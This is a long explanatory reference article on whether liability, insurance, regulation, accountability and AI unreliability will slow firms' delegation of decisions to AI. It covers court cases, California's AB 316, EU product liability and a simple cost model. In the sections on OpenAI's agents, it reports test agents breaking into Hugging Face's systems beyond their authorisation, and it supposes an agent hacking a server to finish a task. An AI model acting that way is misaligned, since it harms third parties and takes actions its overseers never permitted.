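# Liability, accountability and reliability requirements as brakes on handing decisions to AI

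## The claim that ordinary institutions will slow delegation

Delegation here means letting an artificial intelligence (AI) system make or carry out a decision without a person deciding the particular case. A bank delegates when its software turns down a loan application that no employee has looked at. A doctor who reads a program's suggestion and then decides for herself has not delegated. The issue has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and accounts. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on the law of compensation for harm, describes agents already in use, including coding agents that restructure whole codebases and personal agents such as OpenClaw, which wakes on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages on its user's behalf over WhatsApp or Slack.

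Firms and governments have commercial reasons to delegate decisions to AI, since software is cheap and quick. Some researchers fear that they will delegate so much that people lose control of the institutions they live under. Sceptics reply that ordinary institutions will slow delegation. They point to five brakes, meaning things that make delegation more expensive, slow it down or forbid it: lawsuits over the AI's mistakes, insurers' terms for covering those mistakes, official approval, the need for someone to answer for a decision, and the AI's unreliability, especially on long tasks.

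### The competitive pressure to delegate

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if AI keeps getting better at the work people do, without any sudden takeover. It starts from the observation that economies serve human interests largely because they need humans. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. If AI can replace most of that labour, economies will depend less on people, which weakens the main reason they serve human interests.

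Competition pushes firms to loosen human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources. A firm that keeps strict human oversight will then be slower and have higher costs, and may become unable to compete. Investors add to the pressure, because a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The expectation of automation also adds to it, because firms and workers stop investing in skills that they think a machine will soon have, which makes the switch harder to avoid.

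They fear disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to steer the institutions they depend on. In the milder version, people stay rich through ownership of capital or redistribution but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the extreme version, AI-run operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. For either to happen, it is enough that those who resist the pressure to delegate lose ground to those who give in, even if no AI system plots to seize power.

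Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, not from any measurement of what strict oversight costs a firm today. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supplies a more specific mechanism. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback on complex work arrives late and the experts who can judge it are scarce. For some tasks, checking stops being worth the money even where it is technically possible. In the paper's model, firms then deploy without checking instead of holding back, and hidden risks build up.

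### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

The fullest statement of the sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform the economy, but over decades and with people and organisations in charge of it throughout. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising without limit, but argue that the effects lag behind the capabilities. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adjust, and each of these stages can only happen so fast.

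They argue that the limits are tightest in safety-critical areas. Their main evidence is their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. In most of these uses, organisations still relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. Safety was a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the variables in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which no one could know early enough for a prediction to be useful.

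The survey measures how sophisticated the models were, so it shows less about delegation than it may seem to. Organisations could be slow to adopt modern machine learning but quick to use a simple formula to decide cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that such applications have proliferated.

Outside safety-critical work, the evidence for this claim comes from history and usage figures. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The working-hours figure is now two years old and is weak evidence about agents. More recent reviews give some support to the general picture of slow adoption but don't settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates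 that, in many cases, widespread use in healthcare took a further three to five years after AI reached human-level diagnostic accuracy in research, while coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the cases for both slow and fast adoption and calls the current evidence mixed.

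In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the argument that competitive pressure will push firms to delegate to AI. They write that races to cut corners on safety are old, and list the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries as examples. Firms raced because they could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and stopped once regulation made them bear it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor name liability as one of the tools for this, along with standards, inspections and certification. They add that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense", so the risk of error acts as "a natural check against ceding too much control". An organisation would also want to see a system perform reliably in minor matters long before trusting it with major ones.

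The two sides disagree about how much regulation already applies to the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI labour as working in a regulatory vacuum, with few of the taxes, safety standards and wage rules that apply to human workers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated, and that these rules apply whether or not anyone uses AI. Both descriptions can be true, because employment law does not cover an AI system but medical law still covers the hospital that uses one. How much the regulation of organisations that use AI makes up for the lack of rules on AI labour depends on the sector.

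Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions to their argument. They exclude military AI from the analysis, and they concede that social media companies raced to build more aggressive recommendation algorithms while regulators were slow to act. They explain this partly by the difficulty of attributing harm. The cause of a car crash is fairly easy to establish, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done to their users, and companies can't be made to pay for harm that no one can trace to them.

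Narayanan has also accepted more of the competitive-pressure argument than readers of the essay might expect. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra asks him whether he foresees a world in which humans are nominally chief executives but must let their AI make all the decisions because every other company does. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," he answers, adding that he is not sure it is a safety risk and that he expects it to arrive gradually, over decades. The two camps may therefore disagree less about whether this world will arrive than about how quickly it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The brakes matter to the sceptical case mainly because they delay delegation.

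### Four degrees of delegation

Much of this dispute gets muddled because "handing over a decision" covers several arrangements. Four are worth keeping apart:

- AI advises. A doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis and decides for herself.
- AI proposes and a person approves. The system drafts an email, and the user reads it and chooses whether to send it.
- AI acts and a person can stop it. An agent pays a company's invoices while the finance staff watch the account and can freeze it.
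- AI acts alone. A personal agent answers its user's messages overnight, and nobody looks until something goes wrong.

A person still decides the case when the AI only advises or when its actions need meaningful human approval. True delegation begins when the AI itself acts. *Acting with AI* places the legal difficulty at the same point. The chain of causes is short and easy to follow when a user asks for a draft email, but it is long, branching and partly opaque when an agent acts through many steps and services.

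Approval can also become delegation without anyone announcing it. If the person who signs off lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome, the AI has in effect decided. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen often. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that requiring a human to review every AI action removes most of the benefit of automation, so in most scenarios the human becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues say nearly the same about strict oversight.

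The sceptics disagree with them about what else can count as control. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, fail-safes and automatic cut-offs, and the security principle that a system should have access only to what its task requires. Most of these tools apply to the arrangement in which AI acts and a person can stop it, so the sceptics' forecast is compatible with a great deal of delegation in the strict sense. They even expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

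Adoption statistics can combine different degrees of delegation. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this figure includes transcribing dictated notes. They add that only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These uses are all clerical help or advice. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with preventing widespread irresponsible use, though the survey figures cannot show which of these, if any, is responsible.

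### The premises of the sceptical case

Reduced to its steps, the argument from brakes to human control needs four premises:

1. Each brake raises the cost of delegation.
2. The brakes apply where decisions matter most.
3. They last as AI improves.
4. Slower delegation keeps humans in control.

The first claim is false under conditions that simple arithmetic can identify, even though it looks too obvious to need defending. Sceptics can support the second by citing the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses, but protection varies considerably by sector.

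The third premise matters most because AI is improving quickly. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by arguing that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. This describes courts, insurers, licensing bodies and professional rules well, but it fits unreliability poorly, because unreliability is a property of the AI and developers spend heavily to reduce it. The sceptical case therefore combines four brakes that formally remain in place as AI improves with a fifth, unreliability, that weakens. If the other four get much of their force from unreliability, they will weaken too.

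The most direct challenge to the third premise concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts such a loop within two to ten years, ending in systems so capable that the supposed limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain, but they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan (2026) repeats this reservation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference keynote, saying that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity of this kind.

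*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two groups agree on. Both expect that, until AI can do virtually everything top humans can, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable enough. They think AI may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance. They also agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems. The first of these points makes reliability the condition for delegation, and neither group says that industries will keep refusing once the systems meet it.

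On the fourth premise, the guide largely separates the economic case (capability alone will not overcome the barriers to adoption) from the safety case (people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right aims). It says a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other, so even by its account, slow adoption does not prove control. The original essay does connect the two cases by presenting financial controls and safety rules as layers of protection against misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Whether control follows from slow adoption is disputed.

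### When delegation pays

The first three premises are claims about costs, so it helps to write the costs down. Take a deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to work, and suppose it faces a large number of similar decisions. If a person makes them, each one costs H in wages and time, and the firm also expects to pay for the person's mistakes. If the AI makes them, each costs A to run and V to check. The firm then expects to pay for the AI's mistakes, and it must recover whatever it spent on getting permission. Delegation pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

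H − A − V > sL(a − h) + F/N

L is the average loss when a decision goes wrong. The human's error rate is h, and the AI's error rate after checking is a. The liability share, s, is the fraction of the harm that the firm expects to pay for itself, from 0 if others bear all of it to 1 if the firm does. F is the cost of permission, spread over N decisions. The left side is the saving on each decision, and the right side is the extra cost of error plus the cost of permission. This delegation condition is a simplification made for this reference, not a formula from the literature.

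| Brake | Term | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | s | Makes the firm pay a larger part of the harm |
| Insurance terms | s and V | Cover that ignores AI use lowers s; an exclusion raises it again; an insurer may also insist on checks |
| Official approval | F | Adds a cost before the first decision; a ban makes F infinite |
| A responsible person | V | Adds that person's time to each decision |
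| Unreliability | a | Raises the number of errors that the firm may have to pay for |

Competition affects the left side. If a rival delegates and the firm does not, the rival saves H − A − V on every decision and can use the money to lower its prices. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a mechanism in which A falls, V rises, and firms are tempted to stop paying V at all.

The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is related to this inequality. In it, a worker chooses how much of a task to give to an AI and how hard to check the result. Its cost formula includes the worker's effort, the AI's cost, and the costs of checking and of redoing the work when checking catches an error. The model produces abrupt switches in behaviour, which the paper calls phase transitions and describes as generic wherever checking is costly. The delegation condition also has a threshold, so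 a firm can refuse to delegate for years while A and a fall, then start after a small further improvement. The condition has no separate term for redoing the work, though this could be counted in V. It also assumes that the firm pays the same share of the harm for human errors as for the AI's, and that it cares only about averages. A firm afraid of one ruinous lawsuit would be more cautious than the condition implies.

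In an invented example, a human costs $40 per decision and an AI costs $1. Delegation requires no checking or permission, so it saves $39 per decision. An error does $20,000 of harm, and the human makes one in 0.5% of cases.

Suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases. The additional errors do an average of $100 of harm per decision (0.5% of $20,000). A firm that pays for all of this harm refuses to delegate, because it would lose $100 to save $39. If it expects to pay for only a fifth, it delegates, because it loses $20 to save $39, and people outside the firm bear the other $80. The switch comes at s = 0.39, so liability fails to prevent delegation here once the firm expects to escape a little over three fifths of the cost.

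Suppose a reviewer costs $25 a decision and catches enough errors to bring the AI's error rate down to the human rate of 0.5%. The firm that pays for all the harm will now delegate with the reviewer in place, gaining $14 a decision. The firm that pays for a fifth of the harm would also gain $14 with the reviewer, but it gains $19 without one, so it delegates without review. In this example, full liability does not stop delegation, but it gives the firm a reason to pay for oversight that a firm liable for only a fifth of the harm lacks.

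Finally, suppose the AI improves until it errs in 0.3% of cases, fewer than the human. The extra loss is now −$40. With full liability, a human decision costs the firm $140 on average, including $100 for mistakes, and an AI decision costs $61. The larger the share of the harm that the firm must pay for, the stronger its reason now is to hand the decision over. The first premise fails here because the AI got better, and the third premise is that the brakes will last when that happens. A rule that requires a person, or a permission that costs more than $79 a decision, could still hold the firm back. A $2 million approval process costs $200 a decision for a firm that makes 10,000 decisions, and $2 a decision for a firm that makes a million.

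## How the law makes a firm pay for its AI's mistakes

The liability share, s, is a single number in the delegation condition, but it depends on a series of steps: someone suffers harm, learns that a firm's AI caused it, makes a claim, wins or settles, and collects. If any step is missing, the firm pays nothing. A small dispute with Air Canada got as far as an order for the airline to pay.

### One claim, from injury to payment

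Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page linked from the answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction, and exchanged emails with the airline for months without getting it.

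In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that costs someone money. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada answered the claim of carelessness by saying that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

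Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

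The ruling has less authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a firm that did produce its terms might have done better.

On this one claim, the airline had to pay about 125% of the harm. But few people will spend fifteen months pursuing C$650. If only one misled customer in ten went as far as Moffatt, and each had lost the same amount, the airline would pay an average of C$81 per misled customer, or about 12% of the harm. The liability share can be broken down as:

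s = c × w × d

Here c is the fraction of harmed people who claim, w is the fraction of claims that succeed in court or by settlement, and d is the fraction of the loss that a successful claimant recovers. The firm also pays its own legal costs in addition to this. This is also a simplification, but it separates the factors that a change in the law can affect.

The invented firm from the previous section saves $39 a decision by delegating without review and causes an average of $100 of extra harm. If half of its victims claim, half of the claims succeed, and winners recover 80% of their losses, its liability share s is 0.2. It then gains $19 a decision without a reviewer and, as before, doesn't hire one. If a change in the law raises the success rate from 50% to 65%, the liability share rises to 0.26 and the gain falls to $13. That is less than the $14 the firm makes with a reviewer, so it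 hires one rather than going back to human decisions.

### What a claimant must prove

Several organisations and people are usually involved in an AI's mistake. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview of American law, lists the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it, the business that deployed it and the employee who set it running. The AI is not a legal person, so no one can sue it. The main types of legal claim apply to different parties on this list and require different proof.

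| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Deployer or developer | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury and a causal link | Long established, but little tested on agents |
| Software as the user's instrument | Deployer | That the firm was using the software, plus whatever the particular wrong requires | Accepted principle, little tested on agents |
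| Contract made by an electronic agent | Deployer | That the software made an agreement for the firm, which the firm then broke | Enacted in nearly every US state |
| Product liability | Developer | That the AI is a product, that it was defective or lacked warnings, and that this caused harm | Enacted in the EU, disputed in the US |
| Discrimination | Employer, perhaps the vendor | For disparate impact, that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group | Established for employers, under test for vendors |
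| Consumer law | Deployer or developer | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Enacted, but little tested on AI |

Negligence depends on the firm's conduct. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, telling a Congressional Internet Caucus event, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The claimant therefore has to show what a careful firm would have done differently, and nobody has settled this for AI agents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports Senate testimony from September 2026 by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead. A court could decide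 that a firm should not deploy agents it can't supervise, or that automated monitoring is all that reasonable care requires. In the second case, a firm could meet its duty by buying monitoring software. The standard of care may also change as the technology spreads.

If software is an instrument, its acts are legally those of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, under which a computer program is a tool of the person using it and not a legal agent. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a private errand, but a firm can't make that argument about a tool.

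However, the instrument rule does not establish that the act was wrongful, which matters most for hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private claims for losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a server to finish a task and nobody at the firm knew, the break-in may count as the firm's act without the firm having intended it.

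Contract claims avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on fault. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. If a firm's AI purchasing agent orders ten times too much stock, the firm is probably bound by the order. The firm starts with the whole loss and has to find a way to get rid of it, so s begins near 1. This is probably the strongest form of liability for everyday delegation, but it covers only the firm's dealings with its trading partners.

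### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has gone further than most places in writing into law that a firm can't blame its AI. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The definition of AI covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs (Public.Law,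 *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so a chatbot that only retrieves scripted answers might fall outside it.

AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. A claimant in an ordinary negligence case still relies on California's general rule, which the California Legislature restates in its analysis of the bill: people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In the breakdown above, AB 316 can only raise w, and probably not by much, since the argument it removes was already weak. The foreseeability defence may also partly replace that argument. A firm can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company could have predicted what the AI did, and for an agent that finds its own way to a goal, the two arguments can rest on much the same facts. The foreseeability defence should get weaker as incidents accumulate, because a firm can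 hardly call a failure unforeseeable once similar ones have been in the news.

### Claims against the developer

Product liability appeals to claimants because they don't have to show that anyone was careless, only that a defect in the product or a lack of adequate warnings caused the harm. In the United States, they may first have to persuade a court that AI is a product.

The best-known test so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the surviving claims included wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer law, while the judge dismissed a claim for intentional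 infliction of emotional distress. Dickinson Wright reports that the product liability claims also survived.

That ruling decided only that the claims were good enough to continue. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reported that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The judge dismissed Garcia's case before any jury considered whether the chatbot was defective. The parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

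Developers still dispute that they are liable for their AI's mistakes. OpenAI faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't count as a product, "much less a defective one". The claimants amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

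The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

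These rules help claimants because the company usually holds the evidence about why its AI failed. But the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's or those from a wrongly refused loan, and much of what firms now want to delegate to AI is office decisions of this kind. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, which leaves those claims to national law.

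Holding developers liable may make a firm more or less likely to delegate decisions to AI. A developer that expects to pay damages may build a safer system, which lowers the error rate, or charge more for it, which raises the firm's running costs. It may also try to pass the risk back to its customers by contract. If it can't, and victims choose to sue the developer, the firm pays for less of the harm and delegation becomes more attractive.

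### Discrimination and consumer law

People rejected for a job by an algorithm usually never find out why, so very few sue. *Mobley v. Workday* could change that. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its applicant recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace (2025) explains that he relies on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The court has let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, though he does not claim that it was his prospective employer. This is consistent with the rule that software is a tool, because the alleged agent is the company, not its software.

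In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can opt to join. The group may number in the millions. Workday later argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive reports that Lin rejected that argument. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

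When one vendor's system screens applicants for many employers, a flaw in it harms a large group in the same way, and one collective action can combine their claims. Automation can therefore increase a company's exposure, since many human recruiters would make different mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports Judge Lin's reasoning that common evidence could settle the main question however much weight each employer gave to the system's recommendations. At this stage of the case, keeping a human in the final decision has not protected the vendor from a collective claim.

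An executive order of April 2025 directed the Justice Department and the federal employment discrimination agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, but private suits such as Mobley's continue.

Under consumer law, the state can act without waiting for individual victims, and the penalties need not match anyone's loss. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that in a recent social media case, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, which led to a penalty of $375 million at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. Florida's maximum for a wilful violation is $10,000. A firm facing such penalties could expect to pay more than the harm it caused, pushing s above 1. But the penalties apply only if the firm did something unfair or deceptive, and a mistake by an AI system that the firm described carefully may be neither.

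### The suits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, in breach of California's computer crime law. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents did it.

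This lawsuit is an early test of how AB 316 applies to AI agents. Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents, LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off safety filters for the test and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If true, those allegations fit a claim of carelessness better than one of knowing intrusion.

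Because Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, LASST also has to explain why it is suing. It argues that the hack harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring safer development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was still fighting it as of early November.

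Florida brought a broader case on 1 June 2026, when Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation, public nuisance and breaches of consumer law, according to Tom's Hardware. These claims mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and Florida asked to have it returned to state court.

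On 28 September Uthmeier added the agent incidents to his argument and asked a state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article from late October, republished as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, mentions the request but no ruling. The injunction would resemble official approval more than liability, because OpenAI would need permission before acting instead of paying afterwards. It would also bind only OpenAI, not its competitors.

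### Bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to address the problem of intention in hacking law. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

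Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is easier to prove than intent. It is less clear whose recklessness would count. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, while its *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley described the target as users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". Courts know how to establish what a manager knew, but it's hard to see how they would do this for a program.

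Congress has not passed the bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse unless someone reintroduces it. President Trump has repeatedly opposed more AI regulation. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, is a separate bill.

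Two other proposals, neither of which has become law, would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, announced in Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, would classify AI systems as products and so end the argument OpenAI is making in Florida. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released draft legislation on 7 October 2026 to help people harmed by AI sue developers.

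### Whether liability has changed what firms delegate

There is little direct evidence that liability has changed what firms delegate to AI. In February 2023, a year before the tribunal ruled, Air Canada replied to Moffatt's emails that it had noted the problem so that it could update its chatbot. It gave no sign of replacing the chatbot with a person. This fits the arithmetic above, in which moderate liability makes better checking worthwhile.

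OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026 that it had paused training its most capable models. Florida asked for an injunction three days later and LASST sued the day after that, so neither filing can have caused the pause. Florida's original suit had been running since June and might have contributed, but OpenAI said it paused because it needed additional safeguards. The pause concerned OpenAI's own training, so it is little evidence of whether the company's customers became more cautious about letting agents act.

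Supporters of new liability rules also rely on prediction. Hawley told the September hearing that he was "willing to predict" that developers would pay more attention to how they train agents if they knew they would be liable. He may well be right, but firms have very few verdicts from which to estimate their chance of losing a lawsuit.

Researchers could learn more from AB 316 because it changed the law in one state on a known date. They could compare how much California firms delegate to AI with how much similar firms elsewhere do, before and after January 2026. They might find no difference even if liability does deter firms, since AB 316 removes an argument that was already failing and claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

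## Losses that never reach the firm that delegated

A firm can lose in court over its AI's mistake and still pay for very little of the harm. Many victims never reach court. The firm pays for a smaller share of the harm when fewer victims claim (c), fewer claims succeed (w) or less of the loss is recovered (d).

### Firms that can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. Steven Shavell analysed how this affects a firm's incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets uses an AI system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its expected payment is $50,000 a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. The firm would therefore decline to spend $200,000 a year to remove the risk entirely,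 even though doing so would prevent five times that much expected harm.

Shavell found that strict liability can give a poor firm less reason to take care than negligence does. Suppose such a firm expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages, and a precaution costing $40,000 a year would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careful, so the precaution would save it only $25,000 and the firm wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precautions a court expects owes nothing. If the court expects this one, taking it saves the firm the full $50,000. Strict liability is easier for victims to use, however, and the advantage of negligence depends on firms knowing what courts expect, which nobody has settled for AI agents.

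Most decisions that firms delegate put far less than $1 billion at stake, but software can repeat a mistake thousands of times in a day, which human staff would be unlikely to do. If a faulty update causes 5,000 wrong decisions in one day, each doing $20,000 of harm, the total is $100 million, or twice this firm's assets.

Richer firms can limit their losses by putting risky activities in separate companies, as shipping companies often do with each oil tanker. A company could run its riskiest agents through a thinly funded subsidiary in the same way. No firm is rich enough to pay for the largest harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could exceed the whole industry's ability to pay. The risk that firms can't pay for the harm they cause is the usual argument for compulsory insurance.

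### Contracts that move the loss

AI providers' contracts leave much of the risk with their business customers. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 made the customer solely responsible for its use of the model's outputs and for checking their accuracy. The terms also generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a business that pays $20,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million because of the model's errors could recover at most 1% of the loss from the provider.

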